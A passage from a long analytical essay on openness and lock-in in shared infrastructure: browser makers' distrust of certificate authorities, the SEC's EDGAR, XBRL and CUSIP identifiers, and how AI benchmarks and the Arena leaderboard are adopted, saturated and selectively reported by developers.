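Symantec was a harder case. It had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and become the world's leading issuer. In 2015 Google searched the public logs and found a test certificate that Symantec had created for a Google domain without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates but later admitted to more than 2,500. Google then required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016.

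In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, a software developer, found more suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs and posted about them on a public Mozilla forum. Böck's *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (2017) reported that Symantec had issued certificates for sites whose owners hadn't requested them. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) adds that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations.

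Chrome still accepted some of Symantec's old certificates until October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's post. It first rejected those issued before June 2016, and site owners could get replacements from any other trusted authority. Symantec meanwhile agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. The gradual timetable spared visitors many warnings, but Chrome kept accepting certificates from a system that Google no longer trusted.

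Google cut off Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, more cleanly. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unfulfilled promises to improve. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates in November 2024 but accepted existing ones until they expired. It used the log timestamps to tell them apart, which prevented Entrust from backdating new certificates. Certificates could last at most 398 days, so the old ones would all expire within about 13 months.

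Entrust was much smaller than Symantec, so size alone can't explain why Google waited six years. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes persistent problems going back to 2020. Many separate failures may be harder to act on than a dramatic break-in, even if they are good evidence that an organisation is badly run.

### Free certificates with shorter lives

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority backed by Mozilla and others, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and a program on the web server can obtain one without human help. The authority sends the program a random code, the program posts it at an agreed address on the site, and the authority fetches it to confirm that the applicant controls the site. The authority then issues a certificate, which the program renews the same way before it expires. The IETF later published the procedure as an open specification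 that other authorities can use.

A new certificate authority normally waits years before most people have a browser that recognises it. Let's Encrypt avoided this wait because IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for it with a signature, so browsers that did not yet recognise Let's Encrypt accepted its certificates from the start. The signature worked much like a converter between incompatible systems, making an entrant useful despite the incumbents' long head start.

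Firefox users loaded about 40% of pages over encrypted connections in 2015 and around 80% in 2020. Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible for the increase, because browsers also began labelling unencrypted pages as "not secure". Let's Encrypt certificates show who controls a website's name but not which organisation is behind it, much like the cheap certificates that worried KPMG in 2002. Most certificates are now of this kind. They make eavesdropping much harder, but a fraudster who registers a name resembling a bank's can also get one.

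Automation also made it practical to shorten certificate lifetimes. Revocation often fails because a browser doesn't find out about it in time, while an expiry date works without any further message. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) also argues that a certificate becomes less reliable with age, because a site may change hands after the authority has checked it. The ballot added the last three steps in this table, and PostQuantum's *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out their dates:

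| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months |
| April 2015 | 39 months |
| March 2018 | 825 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days |

A site that renews its certificate about once a year under the 398-day limit will have to renew it about eight times a year under the 47-day limit. Doing this by hand would be tedious and easy to forget. Helme reports in *Shorter certificates are coming* that TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained from the vote, called the final cut from 100 days to 47 too drastic and warned that some sites might give up encryption.

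Twenty-five authorities voted for the 2025 ballot, five abstained and none opposed it. All four participating browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) also voted in favour. The authorities knew that browser makers might impose the change even if they refused. In 2019 most authorities had voted against a reduction to about 13 months, and the ballot failed. Apple imposed the limit anyway in 2020, and other browser makers followed.

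### Late openness and the power to refuse

The public logs came 18 years after VeriSign was founded, and Let's Encrypt came two years after that. By then the industry had millions of customers and established ways of working, yet practice still improved. This suggests that openness can still be introduced late.

Browser makers could force changes because an authority is useless to its customers if browsers reject its certificates. Website owners could also switch authorities fairly easily, since certificates from different authorities do the same basic job. Google and Yahoo have similar power over bulk email senders, but nobody has such power over internet routing.

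But browser makers had been able to reject certificate authorities since 1995 and had rarely done so. The logs gave browser makers evidence of authorities' mistakes and let outsiders like Ayer embarrass browser makers into acting. Google also had a strong motive, because attackers had impersonated its websites. The logs depended on the browser makers' power, since a careless authority has little reason to publish its mistakes voluntarily.

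It is hard to say how much practice improved, because nobody can count the false certificates that authorities issued before the logs existed. Sleevi's 2018 talk still described a "crisis of faith" and "rampant detectable misissuance", though better detection would reveal more mistakes even if their true number was falling. Microsoft's *Audit requirements* still accept the old WebTrust and ETSI audits, and authorities still hire their own auditors. Browser makers mostly compensated for weak audits by adding checks that didn't depend on them.

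Introducing a public log of certificates earlier might still have prevented a lot of harm. Ralph Merkle had described the basic method of combining fingerprints in 1979, and a log of the few certificates that existed in 1995 would have been tiny. The delay left hundreds of thousands of people in Iran exposed to an attack that a public log would probably have revealed much sooner.

### The dispute over Article 45

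These repairs gave a few browser makers the power to put an authority out of business without asking a court or a regulator. Google also runs its own authority, so it makes decisions about its competitors.

The EU challenged this arrangement when it revised eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identity, in 2024. Article 45 requires browsers to recognise a special type of certificate from authorities that European governments supervise, and to display the verified identity of the website's owner. Supporters wanted people to know who owned a website. They also objected to a few American organisations overruling authorities that met European legal requirements. They saw Article 45 as a form of open entry, because any authority that meets the published terms has a right to recognition.

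In November 2023 more than 500 researchers signed an open letter against a draft European law that would have limited browser makers' ability to add their own security requirements. They feared that a government could spy on people by getting a supervised authority to issue false certificates, which browsers would have to keep accepting. DigiNotar's history supports their concern. The Dutch regulator had registered it under an earlier European law and did not remove it until 14 September 2011, more than a week after most browser makers had stopped trusting its certificates.

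The final law still requires browsers to recognise the special certificates, but its preamble leaves browser makers free to decide how they encrypt traffic and check that a site controls its name. A browser could therefore take the site owner's identity from one of these government-supervised certificates and secure the connection with a separate certificate from an authority on its own list. Browser makers may also take precautions against a particular certificate if they have substantiated security concerns, but they must notify the regulators. If the national regulator investigates and decides not to withdraw the certificate's special status, it can ask the browser maker to end those precautions.

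## Financial reporting: EDGAR, XBRL and proprietary identifiers

Financial regulators have by law a power similar to the one browser makers acquired, almost by accident, over certificate authorities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, decides what listed companies must publish and in what format. Financial reporting is a useful comparison because its data systems differ so much in openness. EDGAR, the SEC's database of company filings, began with paid access and became free. XBRL, a format for labelling figures in accounts, was open from the start, but companies made many errors when using it. CUSIP, the code that identifies US shares and bonds, is still privately owned after more than fifty years.

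### Why the SEC let a contractor sell its filings

In the early 1980s, anyone who wanted to see a new company filing quickly had to go to the SEC's reference room in Washington. In the SEC Historical Society's *Fireside Chat* (2006), former staff members recalled that 15 to 20 private firms kept employees there full time, and that these employees sometimes tore documents while fighting over them. The speculator Ivan Boesky paid more than one of these firms to alert him to important filings, with a bonus for whichever called first.

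The SEC began testing an electronic filing system with 250 companies in 1985. The full system would cost an estimated $30 million, about a third of the agency's annual budget when it was first planned, and there was no public internet to distribute the filings. The staff therefore planned to have a contractor build the distribution network and sell access at regulated prices, with the fees paying for the system. Under a similar deal, the firm that ran the copying machines in the SEC's reference room already gave the agency free microfiche.

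Congressman John Dingell objected that this plan bypassed Congress's control of spending and gave one company a licence to sell public documents. His hearings delayed EDGAR for years. The government eventually paid for receiving and reviewing the filings, while distribution remained private.

Mead Data Central, owner of the LEXIS/NEXIS databases, won the contract in 1989. According to the Taxpayer Assets Project's *SEC's EDGAR on Net, What Happened and Why* (1993), Mead was to sell each day's filings in bulk for $30,000 to $175,000 a year, and also sold them to its own retail customers for an estimated $240 to $360 an hour. When library groups asked for online access, the contractor claimed that connecting 1,400 libraries could cost $18 million a year. The Taxpayer Assets Project was campaigning against the contract, but the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Plans Free On-Line Access to Filings Via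 Internet Network* also mentions private services charging up to $300 an hour.

### Carl Malamud's free service

In October 1993 the National Science Foundation announced a $660,000 grant for New York University and Carl Malamud's small non-profit, the Internet Multicasting Service, to put EDGAR on the internet for two years. *The EDGAR Project*, by Ginsburg, Kambil and Eisner, explains that Mead had exclusive distribution rights until 1997. The project therefore bought tapes of the filings from Mead and posted them a day late, starting in January 1994.

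Malamud took care not to look like a competitor. In a letter to House subcommittee staff, the Internet Multicasting Service (1993) said that its data would be 24 hours old, that it could serve perhaps 50 users at once, and that it would offer only raw files. It also promised to stop after two years.

The service cost less than $350,000 a year, according to *TAP to SEC on EDGAR Access* (Love, 1995), a letter from the director of the Taxpayer Assets Project. By September 1995, people were retrieving over 17,000 documents a day. At that rate, each one cost about 6 cents to distribute. *SEC, companies scrambling for EDGAR Internet replacements* (Rafter, 1995) describes a reseller who paid LEXIS/NEXIS $18,000 a month for the raw data and charged customers $12.50 a file. The reseller had to sell 1,440 files a month to cover that bill.

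### How close paid access came to lasting

The two-year limit forced the SEC to decide what would happen next, and it left the decision late:

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July | A bill in the House of Representatives would require the SEC to seek proposals for privatising EDGAR |
| Early August | Malamud's group announces that its service will close on 1 October |
| 14 August | SEC staff circulate ideas for ending the agency's role, including a private firm that would charge both companies and readers |
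| 15 August | The SEC says that it will find a way to continue free access |
| 21 August | A vendor offers free access as an alternative to a government service |
| 27 August | The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, announces that the agency will run a free service itself |
| 28 September | The SEC's website begins providing filings |

Love (1995) reported in *Vendor makes Sham Offer for Free EDGAR Access* that the vendor's offer allowed only 20 users at once, for ten minutes each, and that they had to pay to print or download anything. Other vendors argued that taxpayers should not subsidise a competitor, and critics thought Malamud's cost estimates left out telephone support and reliable computers. Malamud offered to lend the SEC the necessary equipment and train its staff for free.

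In a speech reprinted by Love (1995) in *SEC Press Release*, Levitt said that every private offer would have limited the information or attached "too many commercial strings". He argued that taxpayers and shareholders had already paid to compile the filings and should not have to pay again. Vendors kept lobbying after the website opened. Love and Malamud (1995), in *SEC Edgar Database May Not Last*, warned that the vendors wanted to stop the SEC from giving away filings in bulk, a change that would have made it more expensive for new firms to enter the market.

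Free access therefore came within weeks of disappearing, at least for a while. But paid access might not have become permanent, because Mead's exclusive rights were due to end in 1997, the internet was making distribution cheaper, and some firms were willing to give away basic filings to attract customers. A more likely long-term outcome was a limited free service for casual readers and high prices for anyone who wanted to analyse thousands of filings.

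Selling access was reasonable before the internet, and the choice was fairly easy to reverse because readers lost nothing by moving to the free service. The main obstacles were a contract and the companies that profited from it. Even so, the SEC delayed filings on its free service by 24 hours, partly to protect those companies. The delay lasted until early 2002, when a new chairman called it absurd.

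### How XBRL labels a figure

Free filings were still difficult for computers to analyse because they were ordinary text and companies used different names and layouts for the same items. The SEC had tried to solve this by asking companies to copy 20 to 25 important figures onto a separate form, the Financial Data Schedule. But the form wasn't part of the official filing, and auditors didn't have to approve it. Companies gave it too little attention, and the SEC eventually abandoned it because the data were not very usable.

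XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) originated with Charles Hoffman, an accountant in Tacoma, Washington, who began exploring in 1998 how to label accounts with XML, a general language for structured data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants supported a prototype, and an international consortium later took over the format, which has an open specification.

Suppose a company reports revenue of $250 million for the second quarter of 2009. Its printed accounts may show only "250" in a column headed "in millions". In XBRL, the same figure carries its meaning with it:

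| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Tag | Revenues |
| Value | 250,000,000 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Company | Its SEC identification number |
| Period | 1 April to 30 June 2009 |

The tag comes from a taxonomy, a standard list that defines each item and records how items add up. A company that prefers the words "operating revenues" can keep the standard tag and change the label that readers see. If no standard tag fits, the company can create its own, called an extension tag. A cinema chain might add "PopcornSales". A program can read that figure but can't match it to the comparable figure in another chain's accounts.

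The taxonomy also determines whether a figure should be positive or negative. If the company spent $150 million producing what it sold, its gross profit is 250 − 150 = $100 million. The taxonomy already subtracts the cost, so the company should enter it as a positive number. But printed accounts often put costs in brackets, which accountants use for negative numbers. If someone copies the cost as −150, the calculation becomes 250 − (−150), which gives a gross profit of $400 million.

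### A mandate without an audit

Over 100 companies had tried XBRL voluntarily before the SEC made it compulsory. The SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009) applied to companies with more than $5 billion of publicly held shares from June 2009, to other large companies using US accounting rules a year later, and to the remaining companies in 2011. All of them still had to file the ordinary version of their reports.

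At first, for up to two years, the SEC protected a company from liability for a tagging error if the company had made an honest effort and corrected the error promptly. Senior executives did not have to certify the tagged data, and Cooley's *SEC adopts mandatory XBRL phase-in* notes that companies did not need an auditor's assurance either. These terms made XBRL cheaper to adopt, but they repeated part of the arrangement that had failed with the Financial Data Schedule.

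Some commenters on the draft rule wanted independent checks first, and others feared that extension tags would make companies impossible to compare. The SEC expected software and market pressure to catch most errors, and planned to add common extensions to the standard taxonomy each year. It also cited US bank regulators, which had required XBRL since about 2006. After they introduced it, the share of bank reports that failed to meet filing requirements fell from 30% to zero. But banks fill in a fixed form that doesn't allow extension tags, and they must run the regulators' checks before submitting it.

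### Errors in an open format

The first XBRL filings contained many errors. *Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) examined the first round of filings by 400 large companies and found that in a quarter of them, at least one total did not match the sum of its components. Most of these errors came from confusion over debits and credits, which determine a figure's sign. Hoffman's blog, Digital Financial Reporting, reported that about 25% of 422 filings from early 2010 had inconsistent calculations, and only 22% received the top rating on a set of basic checks.

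The magazine CFO reported a much lower error rate, just over 1%, based on about 18,000 errors in 1.6 million tagged facts. Both rates can be right because a filing contains many facts. If a filing had 300 facts, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Debreceny and colleagues counted only faulty arithmetic, and real errors probably clustered in the worst filings. Still, at the 1% rate, an investor comparing one figure across 400 companies would encounter about four wrong numbers. A misplaced minus sign might put a company at the top or bottom of a ranking.

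Companies usually added the tags by hand after finishing their ordinary accounts. The Journal of Accountancy identified this extra step as a significant source of errors in the accounts of 22 early volunteers. Errors were still common in 2014, when Digital Financial Reporting's *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors* reported wrong signs in about half of filings and errors of scale, such as recording 5 instead of 5,000, in 8% to 12%. These rates don't show that filings had become worse since 2010, because the samples and checks differed and many smaller companies had since joined.

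Extension tags caused a different problem, because they can make a correct figure useless for comparison. Suppose one company in ten uses an extension tag for any given item, independently of its tags for other items. An investor who needs three items to calculate a ratio could then do so automatically for only 0.9³, or 73%, of companies. In 2014, the SEC's staff found that the largest companies had reduced their use of extension tags, but smaller companies had not shown the same improvement.

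### Who benefited from the tags

The SEC hoped that XBRL would help small investors catch up with large ones, but early market data suggested the opposite. Because XBRL was introduced gradually, researchers could compare the first companies to use it with similar companies that did not yet have to. Around annual reports, the gap between the buying and selling prices of shares grew at the XBRL companies relative to the others. Trading volume fell, particularly in small trades. Dealers usually widen this gap when they fear that some traders know more than they do, so investors with better software may have gained an advantage. The period overlapped with the financial crisis, but the pattern remained after excluding financial firms. It seemed to weaken somewhat in later years.

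*Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions* (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that after XBRL's introduction, small investment institutions became more responsive to annual reports, and significantly more so than big institutions did. They also became better at picking stocks around the time companies filed. The two findings may be compatible, since even a small investment institution has more skill and money for data analysis than most individuals. In a Columbia University survey published in 2012, only two of 26 analysts and investors (8%) used XBRL data in their work.

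Japan required thousands of companies to adopt XBRL at the same time. Bai, Sakaue and Takeda (2014), in *The Impact of XBRL Adoption*, found several signs that investors were better informed afterwards, including a smaller difference between buying and selling prices. But because the companies all switched together, it is harder to separate the effect of XBRL from other changes in the market.

*The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) found that US companies put more figures in the notes to their accounts once they had to tag those notes in detail. This suggests that a reporting format can influence the content of reports, and the choice of format for AI evaluation results may have a similar effect.

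### What improved the data

A committee organised by XBRL US, the consortium's American branch, wrote automated rules that companies could run before filing. The first rules caught mistakes such as impossible negative values and wrong dates. The CFA Institute's *SEC Filers’ Errors in XBRL Format Dropped 64%* (2016) reported this drop after the rules came into use. The institute, an association of investment professionals, was a member of the committee. The 64% figure covers only errors that the rules could detect, and a rule will often miss a plausible number with the wrong tag.

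This repair was easier because anyone could download the filings and the taxonomy. Academics, data firms and Hoffman could find mistakes without the companies' permission. XBRL US offers its rules for free, as its *Check your work* explains. But the first rules arrived almost seven years after the mandate began. The SEC could probably have avoided many early errors by writing a few of these checks in advance and rejecting filings that failed them.

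Companies used to file one version of their accounts for people and another for computers, so the two could disagree. The SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018) combined them by putting the tags inside the web page that people read. A company now enters each figure once, with a hidden tag that identifies it to a computer. This removes a common opportunity for copying errors, though someone can still choose the wrong tag. The American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption* summarises a study in which share prices reflected financial information faster after the change.

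By 2016 the XBRL mandate had become harder to reverse. In February the House of Representatives passed a bill to exempt many smaller companies, and its supporters argued that XBRL cost these companies more than it was worth. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016), opponents replied that the companies had been filing this way since 2011 and had already learned how. This is a fair argument for keeping XBRL, but it would also apply if the mandate had been a mistake.

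### A private code for public securities

Financial data also need a reliable identifier for the share or bond they describe. In the United States, this is usually a CUSIP, a nine-character code such as 037833100 for Apple's ordinary shares. The American Bankers Association set up the CUSIP system in the 1960s and still owns it. S&P ran the system for decades, until the data company FactSet took over in 2022.

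The international code, the ISIN, is an ISO standard, but for most US securities it contains the CUSIP. Apple's ISIN, US0378331005, consists of a country code, the CUSIP and a check digit. A European bank that identifies Apple shares by ISIN is therefore also using the CUSIP.

Companies pay for a CUSIP when they issue a security, and financial firms pay licence fees to use the codes in bulk. A firm may need a licence even if it already pays a separate data vendor for the codes. The owners argue that somebody has to assign the codes, describe each security accurately and keep the records up to date. They say the fees are for this maintained database, not for the nine-character codes themselves, and that sharing the cost with users keeps fees lower for issuers. This justifies charging something, but it doesn't show that the price is fair, because firms that can't stop using CUSIPs have little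 power to negotiate.

In 2009 the European Commission took the view that S&P was abusing its position by charging unfairly high prices for US ISINs. The Commission settled the case in November 2011 without a final ruling that S&P had broken the law. S&P agreed that for five years it would stop charging firms in the European Economic Area that obtained the codes through data vendors, and would sell vendors and direct customers a basic daily feed for $15,000 a year, adjusted for inflation.

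American firms brought their own antitrust case in 2022 against FactSet, S&P Global, the bankers' association and the CUSIP business. Natale (2026), in *Federal court moves to certify class in Cusip antitrust suit*, reported on 1 September that a New York judge had allowed many other users and data vendors to join as a class. The owners now have more to lose, but the court has not yet decided whether the fees are illegal.

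### The attempt to adopt an open identifier

Bloomberg developed a free alternative to CUSIPs, the Financial Instrument Global Identifier (FIGI), which is now an open standard. But an investment firm that adopts FIGI still needs CUSIPs to trade with everyone else, so it takes on extra work without saving the licence fee. Early users of IPv6 had the same problem because they still needed IPv4 addresses.

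A converter between identifiers would normally help, but CUSIP's licence terms restrict conversion. Bloomberg's free lookup service can find the FIGI that matches a CUSIP, but not the CUSIP that matches a FIGI. The SEC has also strengthened CUSIP's position by requiring a CUSIP for each security on its form for large investors' shareholdings. Investors have been able to add a FIGI to the form only since 2023.

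The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 gave regulators an opportunity to change this by requiring nine federal agencies to agree on common data standards. In 2024 the agencies proposed FIGI as the common code for financial instruments, but they dropped it from the final rule, issued on 8 June 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), they did so because commenters disagreed sharply about its usefulness, benefits and costs. Critics, including the bankers' association, argued that changing codes would be expensive and that FIGI is not a direct replacement. A share can have several FIGIs, for example, because the system distinguishes between trading venues.

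The agencies did not choose CUSIP or ISIN as a common standard either. The Data Foundation's *Fact Sheet Financial Data Transparency Act FDTA Final Rule* says the foundation had recommended using FIGI alongside existing codes. This would have let firms gain experience with FIGI before anyone had to give up CUSIP, though they would have had to maintain both.

XBRL US (2026) reports that the agencies did adopt an open code for companies and other organisations, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Governments promoted the LEI after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out which firms owed money to one another. Organisations pay to register, but anyone can use the codes and look up the records for free. The LEI was much easier to adopt because no private code for legal entities was as embedded in trading as CUSIP was for securities.

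The rule took effect on 1 October 2026, according to *Regulators issue final joint rule for FDTA* (Egan, 2026), but companies' existing reporting requirements stay the same until the agencies take further action (SEC, 2026). Each agency must now decide how to apply the standards to its own forms, and can still choose which codes those forms require for securities.

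## AI benchmarks and leaderboards: what adoption data show

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that 11 leading AI developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases in 2025. This variety suggests that developers are less locked into their benchmarks than investment firms are into CUSIPs, because equally strong lock-in would put a few old tests in nearly every announcement of a new model.

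Of these benchmarks, 63% were used by only one developer, and 39% appeared in only one release. About 72% had come out in the previous three years, including 28% in 2025. AIME 2025, a set of questions from an American mathematics competition for school students, was the most common but appeared in only 47% of announcements. The fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

Lock-in like CUSIP's would look very different from this lack of agreement on tests. But these counts come from marketing material, where developers can leave out any test that makes a rival look good, and one year of data can't show how long developers keep using a test. The lack of agreement is also a problem in itself, because customers can't compare models that have no tests in common.

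### What a Gini coefficient of 0.889 measures

A different dataset seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* used a public registry of 248 benchmarks, of which 134 had a public paper, code and data. A language model inferred each author's institution and country. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the benchmarks. The Gini coefficient by country was 0.889, on a scale where 0 means every country produces the same number and values near 1 mean one country produces nearly all of them.

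The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly benchmark creation is spread across countries. Lock-in depends on whether people keep using the same benchmarks. If a different American laboratory replaced the leading benchmark every year, the coefficient would stay high although nobody was locked in. Everyone could also rely on a single test from 2020 while ten countries produced equal numbers of new benchmarks, which would keep the coefficient low. Model building is just as concentrated. By the study's counts, the same three countries released about 87% of the models whose developers had a known headquarters.

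The study also gave each institution an "authority" score, based on how often researchers cited its benchmarks and how many programmers bookmarked the code. The top three institutions held almost half of the total, and the first alone held 31%. However, the reported figures are inconsistent. The text gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.89 for institutions, but the table of robustness checks starts from 0.675. The study also reports a concentration index (the sum of every institution's squared share) of 0.042, even though the 31% share alone would add 0.096. Influence is probably concentrated, but the exact degree is unclear.

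Only one of the study's tests is directly relevant to persistence. In that test, concentration among benchmarks was estimated to be falling by about 14% a year, but the uncertainty range included no change.

The researchers also simulated evaluators who prefer popular benchmarks but tire of overused ones. Concentration depended mainly on how often new benchmarks appeared and hardly at all on how strongly evaluators avoided stale ones. One new benchmark per 10,000 choices was enough to end the dominance of a single test. That is surprisingly few, since each run had only 10,000 choices and so would have had about one new benchmark. If the general result holds, though, the large number of new benchmarks since 2023 should work against lock-in.

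### The case that famous tests crowd out new ones

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 papers critical of benchmarking practices. It cites a 2021 study by Koch and colleagues, which found that research communities were relying on fewer and fewer datasets and that most of the dominant ones came from a handful of elite institutions. That study predates today's chatbots and their benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence of how the field works now.

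The proposed mechanism is plausible. Researchers often introduce a benchmark alongside a new model, and if the model becomes popular, so does the benchmark. Reviewers then expect later papers to report results on it, even when a more specialised benchmark would suit the work better. Researchers who refuse may struggle to publish. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that researchers who build a rival benchmark still have to show how it improves on the established one.

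The evidence that this keeps good tests from being adopted is weaker. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority became widely used. That would also happen if most new benchmarks were mediocre, or if nobody needed thousands of them.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, offers better evidence. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's mentions in that year's announcements came after this criticism. Nearly half the year remained when FutureHouse published, so developers were using the test at least as much after the criticism as before.

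The measurement of offensive language may come closest to dependence on one supplier. Many researchers use a benchmark called RealToxicityPrompts, which relies on an online service, the Perspective API, to score a model's answers. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, this became the accepted standard despite well-known biases, and the service is due to close. Its users will then have to change method, and nobody will be able to reproduce the old scores exactly.

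### Tests that wear out

Once all the best models score 95% on a benchmark, it can't be used to tell which is better, and a developer with a stronger model has a reason to look for a harder test. This works against lock-in in a way that was absent from the other cases, such as railway track, which stays useful as trains improve.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common it is. They call a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and scores are close to the highest level anyone has observed. For each of 60 benchmarks, they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best and divided it by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result R, they defined a saturation index as

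exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The researchers counted a benchmark as saturated if it scored 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 did. Among benchmarks less than about two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. This difference could be due to chance, but the 43% figure suggests that many tests quickly lose much of their value for ranking models.

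However, the count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86% on a 400-question test, the index calculated with all 400 questions is about 0.05, so the test still separates the models well. With the square root, 20, the index is about 0.86, and the test counts as saturated. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), although the order from least to most saturated changed little.

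Larger tests were also less saturated. Some of this follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Including more questions is still useful advice for anyone designing a test.

Users may keep reporting results on a benchmark after it is saturated. MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, was still the tenth most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements. But turnover in those announcements was fast enough that a poor test won't necessarily stay in use for long. The pattern might be better described as many new benchmarks appearing and a few persisting than as lock-in.

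### New tests, old habits

Developers can replace a benchmark and use the new one in the same way. MMLU has a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which offers ten possible answers instead of four, and a translated version, MMMLU. Both were among the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025. AIME 2025 replaced AIME 2024 with new questions in the same format. Each year's competition has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds more than 3 percentage points to a score.

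Ranking models by a single average score has survived all of these replacements, and so has vagueness about what the score means. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but Baack and colleagues found that only 54% of the announcements that mentioned it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and one developer moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". None of the 231 highlighted benchmarks covered safety or bias, which developers usually address in more technical documents.

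These habits persist although switching would take almost no work. A developer that added error bars when its rivals didn't would make its own results look less certain than theirs, and most readers simply want to know which model is best. Developers also increasingly report their models' results on benchmarks they helped to create. There were 36 such benchmarks, just over half of them from 2025. Neither a converter nor an open specification would remove these incentives. A gatekeeper such as a large customer might, by refusing to consider scores without error bars.

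### Arena becomes a company

The strongest candidate for lock-in is a leaderboard. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena and is now simply Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, using a method called the Bradley–Terry model that takes account of the strength of each opponent. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, the chance that it wins a vote, ignoring ties, is

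1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

Arena has a network effect. More visitors cast more votes, which make the ranking more precise. A more precise ranking gives developers more reason to submit their models and visitors more reason to come. LMArena published its ranking code and some of its data, and told readers that anyone could audit the leaderboard. A competitor that copied the code would still have to attract its own visitors.

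In January 2026, investors valued the company that runs the ranking at $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks, so it has a financial reason to keep them happy, as auditors do when their clients choose them. It also has a reason not to favor them, because a ranking that people no longer trust would be worth little. The conflict of interest makes outside checks more important, though it doesn't prove that the ranking is biased.

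### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough outside check, predates the company's big fundraising. It covers 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear less often than rival models.

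The team collected 5,800 battles from Arena in early 2025 to find models that developers were testing in secret. The battles included the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the whole period. Another 16 Meta versions were on Arena's leaderboard for images, and none of the private versions came from academic laboratories. A developer could test many versions, publish the best score and withhold the rest.

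The team also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

Developers that run their own models can keep every question Arena's visitors send to them, so more battles also mean more data:

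| Type of model | Number of models | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% |
| Downloadable weights only | 83 | 29.7% |
| Fully open | 41 | 8.9% |

Part of this gap exists because there are more proprietary models, but even per model, they received about 1.4 times as much data as those with downloadable weights and 2.4 times as much as fully open ones. This advantage matters because training on Arena data appears to help a model do well on the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fixed training budget from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test made of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

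### Luck, selection and Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models scored between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but choosing the best of several noisy scores is exactly how a developer can benefit from noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer enters identical copies and reports only the highest score, it can expect the following gains from luck alone:

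| Copies entered | Expected gain, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 22 |

These gains are smaller than those in the researchers' simulation, which the paper reports inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The simulated versions differed in quality, so larger gains are possible. If the chosen model stays on the site and collects new votes, a gain from luck fades, but a gain from a real difference between versions remains.

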